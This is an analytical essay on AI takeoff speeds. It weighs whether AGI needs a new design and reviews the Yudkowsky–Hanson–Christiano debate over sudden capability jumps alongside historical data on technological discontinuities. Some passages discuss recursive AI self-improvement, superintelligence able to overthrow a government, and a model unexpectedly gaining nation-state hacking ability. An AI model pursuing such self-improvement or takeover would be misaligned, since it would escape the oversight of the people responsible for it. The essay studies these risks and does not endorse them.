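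In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his essay pointing to his later work on algorithmic progress. He argues there that people exaggerate the long series of small improvements behind LLMs, and that the real improvements depended on LLMs' need for large amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like design would not share. If he is right, the history of LLMs is little guide to how quickly his design would improve. But his two-year limit also requires the first version anyone builds to be efficient, and the brain shows only that an efficient design exists. His scenario is possible, but the reply describes the more likely course.

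Even if a new design must come first, this route might not take long. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that most of the development time for earlier designs was spent waiting for laboratories to scale up, whereas a design invented in 2030 could use computing power that already exists.

### DeepMind's middle view

Genewein and colleagues take a position between the sceptics and those who think current methods are enough. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard recipe will not produce AGI, but they distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They count continual learning, better memory and reliable decision-making as evolutions, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. A paradigm shift would be something like an entirely new architecture or training method. They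 think AGI will require some evolutions and leave open whether it will also require a shift.

This distinction resolves part of the disagreement. Continual learning is close to what Chollet and Byrnes say is missing, and DeepMind expects it to come from extending current systems. Genewein and colleagues treat adding world models to existing systems as an evolution, but they also mention explicit world models among the possible results of a paradigm shift. LeCun could be right about which ability is missing while overestimating how much has to change to supply it.

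Genewein and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that current methods might go far. Mathematicians have defined an ideal agent that performs as well as possible on average across all computable environments. No computer could run it exactly, but most of what it does reduces to prediction, and training a large enough network to predict better could in principle approach that ideal. Genewein and colleagues call this argument incomplete and inconclusive. It also doesn't address whether the necessary computing power would be affordable.

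Their main subject is what happens after AGI, and they describe four routes from there to superintelligence:

- scaling up computing power, models and data
- paradigm shifts
- large groups of AI agents working together
- AI that improves AI

The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up the others. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a November essay for the DeepMind Institute, keeps the same four routes.

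According to Genewein and colleagues, the most likely trigger for a paradigm shift is a limit on what researchers can achieve by extending the current paradigm. Researchers could reach such a limit if some flaw made it impossible to rely on large, ready-made datasets. Such flaws might include models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently, their vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in text, and an inability to form concepts that people haven't already put into words. A shortage of good data could also lead researchers to designs that need less of it.

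Laboratories have less need for a new design whenever extending the old one works, and so far each of those flaws has eased to some degree in newer models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* agrees with DeepMind's safety plan that laboratories will avoid new designs while scaling still brings gains. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. But Genewein and colleagues think that if AI researchers were as capable as human ones, a laboratory could probably run about twenty times as many of them within hours by diverting computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. If current methods stall only after AI has become that good at research, the search for a replacement could be much shorter than LeCun's decade.

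## The case that capability will jump

Byrnes expects a sudden leap because he expects a new design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a leap could happen with or without a new design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes three ways it might begin. Researchers could make a basic breakthrough, a collection of self-modifying programs could find a series of improvements that doesn't level off, or someone could give existing methods far more computing power than anyone had tried before. Getting from there to superintelligence might take years, days or even seconds.

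In a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which later became a book, Yudkowsky argued that capability would jump. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many machines over decades. Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Christiano in 2021.

### Five sources of jumps

In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky named five things that can break a trend. He explained the first three in his essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

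- Cascades: one improvement opens the way to the next. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing.
- Cycles: the output of a process feeds back into the same process. In a nuclear reactor, each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others.
- Insight: one abstract idea makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did.
- Recursion: a system improves whatever is doing the improving. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but could not use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations. An AI could use each gain in its search for another.
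- Unknown unknowns, which Yudkowsky first called "magic": people in the eleventh century could not have predicted what people can do now. He adds that a very capable AI would seek out the useful surprises and ignore the rest, so human ignorance is more likely to make people underestimate such an AI than overestimate it.

Cascades, cycles and recursion mostly explain why progress might become fast, but fast progress could still be smooth. An insight can cause a true jump in performance by making many problems easy at once. Unknown unknowns could speed up progress or cause a jump.

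### From ape to human

Yudkowsky relies heavily on human evolution as evidence that capability can jump. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first step made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear weapons. The second step took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when animal life diversified. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, would be about a year.

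Yudkowsky also sees no sign that intelligence became harder to improve as it evolved. He argues that if each gain had been much harder to evolve than the last, other species would have had time to nearly catch up with the leader, as happened with poison. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of its nearest competitors, whereas humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence.

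Christiano replies that evolution had been selecting for something else. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump is possible only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI Impacts makes the same reply and infers that somebody who had aimed at human abilities from the start could probably have built a humanlike but somewhat less capable mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

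Hanson gave a different explanation on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2014. He argued that human brains differ from those of other primates just enough to let people pass on innovations, so knowledge builds up over generations. If that explains most of the gap, AI may not make a similar leap, because language models already learn from what people have written.

Yudkowsky answers both points. He says nobody selected early humans for nuclear engineering either, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for it. He also suggests that people may have only just begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, because they have to explain things slowly in words, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills from one another.

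Christiano's reply is convincing for abilities that companies are trying to build, but less reassuring about others. If capability jumps where nobody has been optimising for it, a dangerous ability that developers neither want nor measure is a likely place for a jump. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" an ability in its model Mythos to hack at the level of a nation state. Even if that description is fair, it doesn't show that the ability was above trend. Hacking is also closely related to programming, which companies do work on directly.

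### The chain reaction

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on a number called *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial fission leads to a total of

*1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)*

fissions. That is 100 when *k* is 0.99 and about 1,700 when *k* is 0.9994. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times.

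Yudkowsky argues that a tiny, smooth change in an input can completely change what a system does. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to find a fifth as much improvement again. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. An AI with *k* above 1 would keep improving.

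Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that AI might well be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, but perhaps only a month before. His reason was that a feedback loop behaves very differently when each improvement leads to 1.001 further improvements rather than 0.999, because the gains then keep growing instead of dying out.

The reactor shows that such thresholds exist, but gives no reason to think that AI is near one. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. A reader of his 2008 essay objected that Fermi had a precise theory, which he used to predict that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast or long enough to dominate the world. It would take the argument more seriously if measurements of the relationships involved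 implied very fast growth.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't determine how fast growth will be. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy behaves as if its *k* were slightly above 1, and it takes decades to double. Fermi's reaction was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without those late neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second at a *k* of 1.0006. For AI, Yudkowsky thinks the equivalent question is whether a system can reinvest its gains immediately, by rewriting its software or renting computers, or has to wait for somebody to build new chip factories.

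A threshold can also lie outside the AI system. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that gradually improve until one can reach the next island.

AI Impacts replies that people invest more when they expect a large reward. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would not jump. This is a sensible argument about markets, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because a more capable weapon is more dangerous to the people it is aimed at, however much it cost.

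### The missing last part

Some inventions do nothing useful until they are complete. Yudkowsky observes that the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly at all, not by building an existing one with four times the wingspan. If general intelligence works like this, researchers could add part after part with little gain in performance until the last part made the whole system work. Unlike the feedback arguments, this argument requires a true jump in performance.

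Even Hanson accepts that capability might jump if researchers learned to copy a human brain into a computer, because a copy that almost works would not be very useful.

Anyone making this argument about other kinds of AI has to explain why partial versions would be useless. Alexander notes that interns can do much of a laboratory's work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems, so a researcher can be valuable without having every ability. AI Impacts points out that human general intelligence works despite being well short of the ideal.

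A finished machine that fails when any part is removed may still have had useful earlier versions. Yudkowsky explains how such a machine can evolve. One gene may spread because it is useful alone, and a second because it works well with the first. A new version of the first may then depend on the second. The result stops working without either gene, although every step towards it was an improvement. Human intelligence must have evolved through useful steps of this kind, so it is poor evidence that capability will jump when one last part is added.

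Language models have also been useful despite lacking abilities, such as continual learning, that many researchers consider essential. The argument for a jump is stronger for the brain-like design that Byrnes expects, if that design has no useful early version.

### One key insight

If intelligence is simple, researchers might discover it in a few steps, or even one, each bringing a large gain. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument and finds it weak. People have invented many simple things, and jumps have still been rare, so proponents would need a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among those inventions. The algorithm might also be deep learning. In that case researchers have already found it and mostly need to add computing power, which would normally bring gradual progress.

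Hanson doubts that intelligence is one thing. In his 2014 post he describes it as an average over many mental tasks, which a mind performs by combining many specialised modules. A system that did well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules, and there would be no single place to improve it. He compares the idea of one team inventing superintelligence to the idea, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith could forge "industry".

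He mainly argues against the idea that one small project could overtake the rest of the world, which is a separate question from whether capability jumps. If somebody published a great insight and every laboratory adopted it within a month, AI capability would jump without any laboratory pulling ahead.

### The rest of AI Impacts' list

AI Impacts had assessed eleven arguments for a jump around the arrival of AGI by early 2018. None convinced its researchers, although they consider the question open. Four of the eleven are the arguments from human evolution, feedback, one algorithm and outside thresholds. These are the other seven:

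| Argument | AI Impacts' response | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences in brain size seem to matter a lot, so more hardware could bring outsized gains | Developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware if it paid off so well | Fast progress, or a jump if much more hardware suddenly became available |
| A developer could run many copies of the first AGI | The copies would replace many copies of slightly worse software | A larger effect from a jump that has some other cause |
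| Finding a design takes far more computing power than running it, so the finder could run vast numbers of systems | Much the same, though AI Impacts may have missed a stronger version | A larger effect from a jump that has some other cause |
| AGI could start high on measures where nothing scored before | Any important new ability would also move older, broader measures | A jump |
| AlphaZero, which mastered several games, may have been a jump | AI Impacts had not checked, and one case would say little about the next | A jump |
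| The first AI to match people at everything will be far better at some things | People can often use machines for those things earlier | A jump in particular skills |
| AI might become far more valuable when it overtakes people | People's skills vary, and AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times | A jump in economic value |

The two arguments about running many systems show how easily people can confuse scale with a jump in capability. A million copies of a new model would change the world suddenly only if that model were much better than the one people were already running.

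### How both sides read the rise of language models

Yudkowsky thought the arrival of OpenAI's GPT models was surprisingly sudden. Matthew Barnett showed that they had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts text. Gwern replied that nobody could have said beforehand at which score on that test a model would become useful. Yudkowsky went further and said that somebody might be able to find smooth underlying trend lines even as the world ended.

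Yudkowsky is right that a smooth trend can hide a sudden change in what AI can do, but this also makes his view hard to test. As Alexander put it, Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, and the two look the same until then. In 2022 they did find something to bet on, which was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by the middle of the decade. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Alexander had suggested in advance that such a result should move people a little towards Yudkowsky. A small shift seems right, because steady growth that was faster than Christiano expected would also explain the result.

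Hanson thought language models supported his view. He wrote *Foom Update* ("foom" is the debaters' nickname for a sudden climb to superintelligence) when the new models were still mostly demonstrations. He observed that they did essentially nothing to improve themselves, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. By 2023 he put the chance of Yudkowsky's scenario at well under 1%. The scenario requires an advance that is large, broadly useful and secret, and he considers each of those properties rare.

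Hanson's first observation is out of date, because METR now attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. His second is evidence against one laboratory leaving the rest behind, but not against a jump by the whole field. Hanson also wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow. Language models gained a wide range of skills from one general training method, without anyone building a module for each.

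The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* nevertheless favours Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights rather than a few big ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One reply is that the Transformer, the network design behind both models, was a simple idea, and that most of the difference between the two came from extra computing power. On that account there was a key insight, but its benefits arrived gradually as laboratories added computing power.

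By 2026 much of the argument had moved from whether AI progress would jump to how fast it would be. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI think AGI will arrive soon but take a long time to transform the physical world. She proposes asking how many years of ordinary technological progress AI would produce in each calendar year.

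Christiano now thinks AI could advance very quickly. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also sees a 50% chance of disaster if laboratories proceed as fast as they can. Smooth but very rapid progress would be enough to fulfil the one-year forecast. It would also be as fast as some versions of the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky predicted, which he thought could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

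## What studies of technology cycles found, and how often technologies jump

Yudkowsky and Hanson both drew mostly on single cases from the history of technology, such as Fermi's reactor and the Industrial Revolution. Management researchers have followed whole industries over decades to see how one design replaces another. AI Impacts has examined dozens of performance records to see how often progress jumps.

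### The technology cycle

*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), by the management researchers Anderson and Tushman, is the best-known account of how designs replace one another. It describes a cycle that begins with a technological breakthrough. Companies then try out many versions of the new technology, which compete with each other and with the older technology. Anderson and Tushman call this period an "era of ferment". Eventually one version becomes the industry standard, or dominant design, and companies refine it in small steps until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.

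Anderson and Tushman tested this account on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980, and minicomputers (machines smaller and cheaper than mainframes) from 1958 to 1982. They classed a design, or a narrow range of similar designs, as dominant if it made up more than half of new sales for at least four years. For manufacturing processes, they used new installations instead of sales.

Where patents were not a major factor, a breakthrough generally led to a single standard, and sales always peaked after the standard had emerged. The breakthrough version never became the standard, and the standard was not the best-performing design of its day. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) traces the idea of a dominant design to studies of the car industry in the 1970s. Those studies suggest this is because early versions appeal to a few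 users with particular needs, and the standard then combines features from several of those versions into something more people want.

This delay in adoption would let people see a new kind of AI before it became widespread, but it may not protect them. The most capable system in existence could do great harm without ever winning half the market.

Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress in the cement, glass and minicomputer industries came during eras of ferment, before the industry had settled on a standard. This contradicts the common assumption that a technology improves slowly at first and fastest once a standard is set. It is also evidence against the view that most progress comes from refinement, though perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. The hypothesis they set out to test covered all improvement outside the era of incremental change, so the total may include the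 gain from the breakthrough itself. These three industries are also a narrow basis for a forecast about AI.

In a 1986 study of airlines, cement and minicomputers, summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Tushman and Anderson distinguished two kinds of breakthrough by their effect on established companies. Competence-enhancing breakthroughs build on the skills these companies already have and tend to strengthen their position. Competence-destroying breakthroughs make much of their know-how useless and let newcomers in. The data supported this distinction, although the airlines had no competence-destroying breakthroughs to test it on.

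In 1990 Anderson and Tushman predicted that competence-destroying breakthroughs would lead to longer eras of ferment, and that newcomers would introduce the eventual standard. They found that both the length of the era and the type of company that introduced the standard depended on how the breakthrough affected existing skills.

Reasoning training looks competence-enhancing, because laboratories could add it with the engineers and data centres they already had. The brain-like design that Byrnes expects would make much of their expertise obsolete. If it followed the predicted pattern, rival versions would compete for a relatively long time. That is only weak evidence against his two-year limit on the step to superintelligence, because programmers can try out new ideas without building anything like the new kiln a cement maker needs.

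### Where one design ends and the next begins

Murmann and Frenken reviewed all the empirical studies of dominant designs they could find and concluded that researchers often meant different things by the term. Some applied it to a whole product and others to one component. Some thought a dominant design emerges once in a product's life, while Anderson and Tushman thought a new one emerges after each breakthrough. Researchers also disagreed about why a design wins and which industries the theory covers.

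Whether a change in car engines counts as a new dominant design depends on the level of detail. The internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electric motors by 1902, and the V-8 engine became the standard in the 1930s. The V-8 was a new dominant design for arranging cylinders, but internal combustion remained the dominant way to produce motion throughout those decades.

Part of the dispute over reasoning models probably arises because Chollet looked at how o3 arrives at an answer, while DeepMind looked at the general method behind it.

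Murmann and Frenken propose treating a product as a set of nested cycles. Its core consists of the parts that affect many of its functions, and these are very hard to change successfully. Products with the same core share a dominant design, even if their other parts go through rapid cycles. An AI company could therefore keep the transformer for years while repeatedly replacing its training methods.

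A design can become the standard without being the best. It may win because it is cheaper to mass-produce, or because people want whatever their friends and colleagues already use. JVC's VHS video format beat Sony's Betamax, which reached the market first. Some researchers mainly credit JVC's decision to license VHS to many other manufacturers.

Anderson and Tushman also think people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect. Their definition requires four years of market leadership, so reasoning models were still too new to qualify by late 2026.

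### Trajectories and S-curves

In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi offered a related account based on what engineers know rather than what companies sell. *Technology and the Economy* (Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini, 2002) describes a technological paradigm as a body of knowledge, a shared sense of how to improve things, and often a basic template for the product. An aeroplane's template includes features such as take-off weight, speed and range. Engineers improve these features along a fairly regular path, which Dosi calls a trajectory. The most famous example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

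Trajectories are regular because engineers mostly explore techniques close to the ones they already use, and each solution builds on earlier ones. Dosi and colleagues expect a trajectory to hold under different market conditions and to break mainly when the underlying knowledge changes radically. If they are right, a steady trend in AI is evidence about the current paradigm but weak evidence about what would happen under another one.

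Progress along a trajectory can also slow, as in the technology S-curve that Richard Foster, a management consultant, popularised in the 1980s. MIT's lecture notes *Managing the Innovation Process* present the curve alongside the technology cycle. Performance rises slowly while engineers learn the basics, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology approaches a limit. Foster urged companies to watch for this slowdown and move to a new technology before a rival did.

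The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

*y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

Here *y* is performance at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate, and *t₀* is the time when performance reaches half the ceiling. Performance grows at a rate of *k(1 − y/L)*. When performance is only 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of *k*, so the data contain almost no evidence of the ceiling.

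Suppose a capability score starts at 1 and initially doubles every year. Three possible ceilings would give these scores:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 7.94 | 7.99 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 100 | 970 | 7,662 |

After three years, the scores for the two higher ceilings are within 1% of each other, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide, but by year 15 one score is nearly eight times the other.

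Even perfect measurements of a technology's early growth may not show where it will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe S-shaped curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. They plot four, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, which match exactly until each begins to slow, so no amount of data from before the slowdown could distinguish them. Real technologies might behave like this if, for example, the first people to adopt a product had little in common with those who came later.

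Forecasts tend to predict slowdowns too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

This is partly a result of the fitting method. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. The survey recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually means giving recent data more weight. An S-curve fitted to AI scores is therefore likely to show a plateau just ahead, whether or not one is there. A test scored out of 100 has a known ceiling, but that ceiling doesn't show where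 the limits of AI are.

Many technologies don't follow a single S-curve. The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis reported in 2005 that technologies often improve in irregular steps, with long periods of no progress followed by spurts. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for so long that arc-discharge lamps overtook them. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Linotype machines, which cast lines of metal type for printers, got faster quickly after 1886, then stayed at about 10,000 characters an hour until around 1960, when their speed surged again. A company that had followed Foster's advice might have abandoned either technology too early. Similarly, a year without progress in AI would be poor evidence that the current paradigm had reached its ceiling.

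### How often performance jumps

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials lose their electrical resistance. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of at least a century. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can raise several measures at once. Eighteen of the trends had no jump.

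Most of the 88 are doubtful, because the earlier trend was too unclear to show what people should have expected. Only ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
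| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
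| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

About half of these jumps came from new basic designs: the first telegraph cable, the transatlantic aeroplane, nuclear weapons, the missile and the superconductor. The ship, the gun and the bridge were enlarged versions of familiar designs.

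Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks at why each jump happened. Nuclear weapons had several unusual advantages. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent about $23 billion on them (in 2018 dollars). By the time physicists understood that they were possible, they were already worth building on a huge scale. They also need a critical mass of material to work. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, while the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

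Other jumps came from unusual priorities. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, though it was inaccurate and carried only a small shell. Grace suggests that somebody could have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had a good reason to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, never filled its cargo holds, and lost money for years.

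Aeroplanes and ballistic missiles each had to pass a threshold before they could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they first had to be able to fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By the time they could, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, so the first one to do so was bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump. Similarly, if a dangerous AI ability requires several skills, developers who test each skill separately will have the best chance of predicting it.

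### What the count says about other technologies

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so that figure is too high for technology in general, and it describes its results as a loose upper bound. It may have missed a few jumps because some of the records cover only short periods, but this probably affects the figure much less than its choice of trends.

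Jumps were also more common in measures of a single feature, such as a ship's size or a building's height, than in measures closer to what a product was for, such as how much cotton one worker could gin in a day. The 16 trends of the first kind contained 73 of the 88 jumps. The six of the second kind contained two, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the pattern is plausible because people can usually increase one feature by sacrificing others. It is a reason to expect more jumps on individual AI benchmarks than on measures of how much useful work an AI system can do.

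Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He decided, mostly from the entries and his own judgement, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four technologies, or 8% of the list.

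That discount looks about right. AI Impacts had examined eight of the same technologies and found clear jumps of over a century's worth of progress in three, while Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps. The same ratio would leave four or five of his 12. Sempere also warned that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. His list is more useful for estimating how common jumps are, and AI Impacts' measurements for checking whether a particular jump was real.

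Sempere estimated that a technology that jumps has about a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. For AI, he raised his estimate of the chance of a large, clear jump from roughly 10% to 30%, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2% if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He said he had no principled way to make this adjustment. He also noted that someone might apply such figures only while people do the research, a condition that AI's growing role in research has already weakened.

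Measuring jumps in years is also a problem because AI improves so quickly. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, a ten-year jump in task length would mean about 17 extra doublings, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person about 70 years of full-time work. AI Impacts would not count a two-year jump, but it would multiply task length by about 11, which could easily take a model past a dangerous threshold. A low rate of ten-year jumps in ships and bridges is therefore only weak evidence that AI will not make a dangerous jump.

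### Why new designs are more common than jumps

Anderson and Tushman use the word "discontinuity" for a breakthrough that changes an industry's products or how it makes them, while AI Impacts uses it for a jump in performance. An industry can therefore have many breakthroughs but few jumps in performance. For example, jet engines replaced propellers without airspeed records jumping ahead by ten years' worth of progress.

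Even the finding that most progress comes during eras of ferment is compatible with smooth improvement. Suppose a technology improves by 1 point a year during 20 years of refinement, and by 3 points a year during ten years of ferment. The ferment produces 60% of the progress. But if engineers set a new record every year, each record adds three years' worth of progress at the old rate after only one year has passed. That puts it two years ahead of the old trend, so AI Impacts would find no jump of ten years.

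Some new designs mainly change the rate of progress. After the invention of the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery, which was also a jump, and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Other breakthroughs barely change the measure people care about. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment for syphilis, but AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the decline of American deaths from the disease.

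The two kinds of research also track different products. AI Impacts mostly tracks record holders, whereas research on dominant designs tracks what most customers buy. A breakthrough can raise the record years before a more modest version becomes the standard, so the two may date a change to different decades.

Some researchers define a breakthrough as a performance advantage so large that no improvement to the older technology could make the older one competitive. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argue that the evidence for such sudden advantages is poor. Over the long run, performance has improved exponentially in every field that Magee and others have studied. In a fast-moving field, a few missing records can make steady progress look like a leap. If performance doubles every year and nobody records it for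 five years, the next figure will be 32 times the last one.

Park and Magee conclude that nobody has demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in performance. That conclusion seems too sweeping, because missing records can hardly explain the jump that came with nuclear weapons. But AI Impacts relied on judgement to decide which jumps were clear, and some of the less extreme ones might fail a formal statistical test.

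Park and Magee prefer to look for breaks in knowledge, using patent citations. Their best method picks out patents that join separate lines of research and contain ideas that survive in later patents. In a test on magnetic data storage, it identified three patents behind a breakthrough in the sensors that read disks. But an idea's survival can be measured only after other inventors have built on it, so the method is much better at finding past breakthroughs than at recognising new ones.

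## Semiconductors and aircraft engines

Engineers have often tried to predict breakthroughs by working out where the existing technology must fail. This worked in aviation, where a young British pilot argued in the late 1920s that speeds above 500 mph would need a new kind of engine, and jets later replaced propellers in fast aircraft. The same kind of reasoning failed repeatedly in chipmaking, and companies spent heavily on successors to a technology that kept improving for decades.

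### From vacuum tubes to chips

The first electronic computers, in the 1940s, calculated with vacuum tubes, which are glass bulbs that switch electric currents. Physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor, which does the same job in a sliver of solid material, in 1947. Manufacturers began putting transistors into computers between 1953 and 1956. Around 1960 engineers learned to make several transistors and their wiring together on one chip, called an integrated circuit. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extrapolated from a few early data points that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, a thousandfold increase to about 64,000. This trend became known as Moore's law, and its pace later settled at a doubling about every two years.

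The best long record of computing performance is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), which compares 253 devices, starting from arithmetic by hand. Its unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Performance has improved over hand arithmetic by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

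Computing progress sped up sharply around the Second World War, before the transistor, when new machines used electrical relays and vacuum tubes. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated that computing had become perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the war, or about 2.3% a year. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55% a year. Each year on the new trend therefore brought as much progress as 19 years on the old one, so AI Impacts calculates that a computer one year along the new trend was already 18 years ahead of the old trend.

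The transistor would have had to beat this much steeper trend to count as even a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, which reproduces Nordhaus's chart, reports that computing improved about tenfold every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. That leaves about 44% a year for the four decades before, so a ten-year jump would have been a gain of nearly 40 times. Nordhaus's data include vacuum-tube computers until 1961, five years after the first transistor computers. Few customers would have kept buying vacuum-tube computers if transistors had made computing 40 times cheaper. Nordhaus also highlights only one major break, which came during the war.

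The number of computations per kilowatt-hour jumped when computers moved from tubes to transistors, then grew more slowly for as long as computers used separate transistors. Although the transistor was a new basic design, it does not seem to have caused a large, sudden drop in the cost of computing. Its main advantage was that engineers could keep making it smaller.

### When smaller stopped meaning faster

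For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor improved nearly everything about it at once. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

*capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency*

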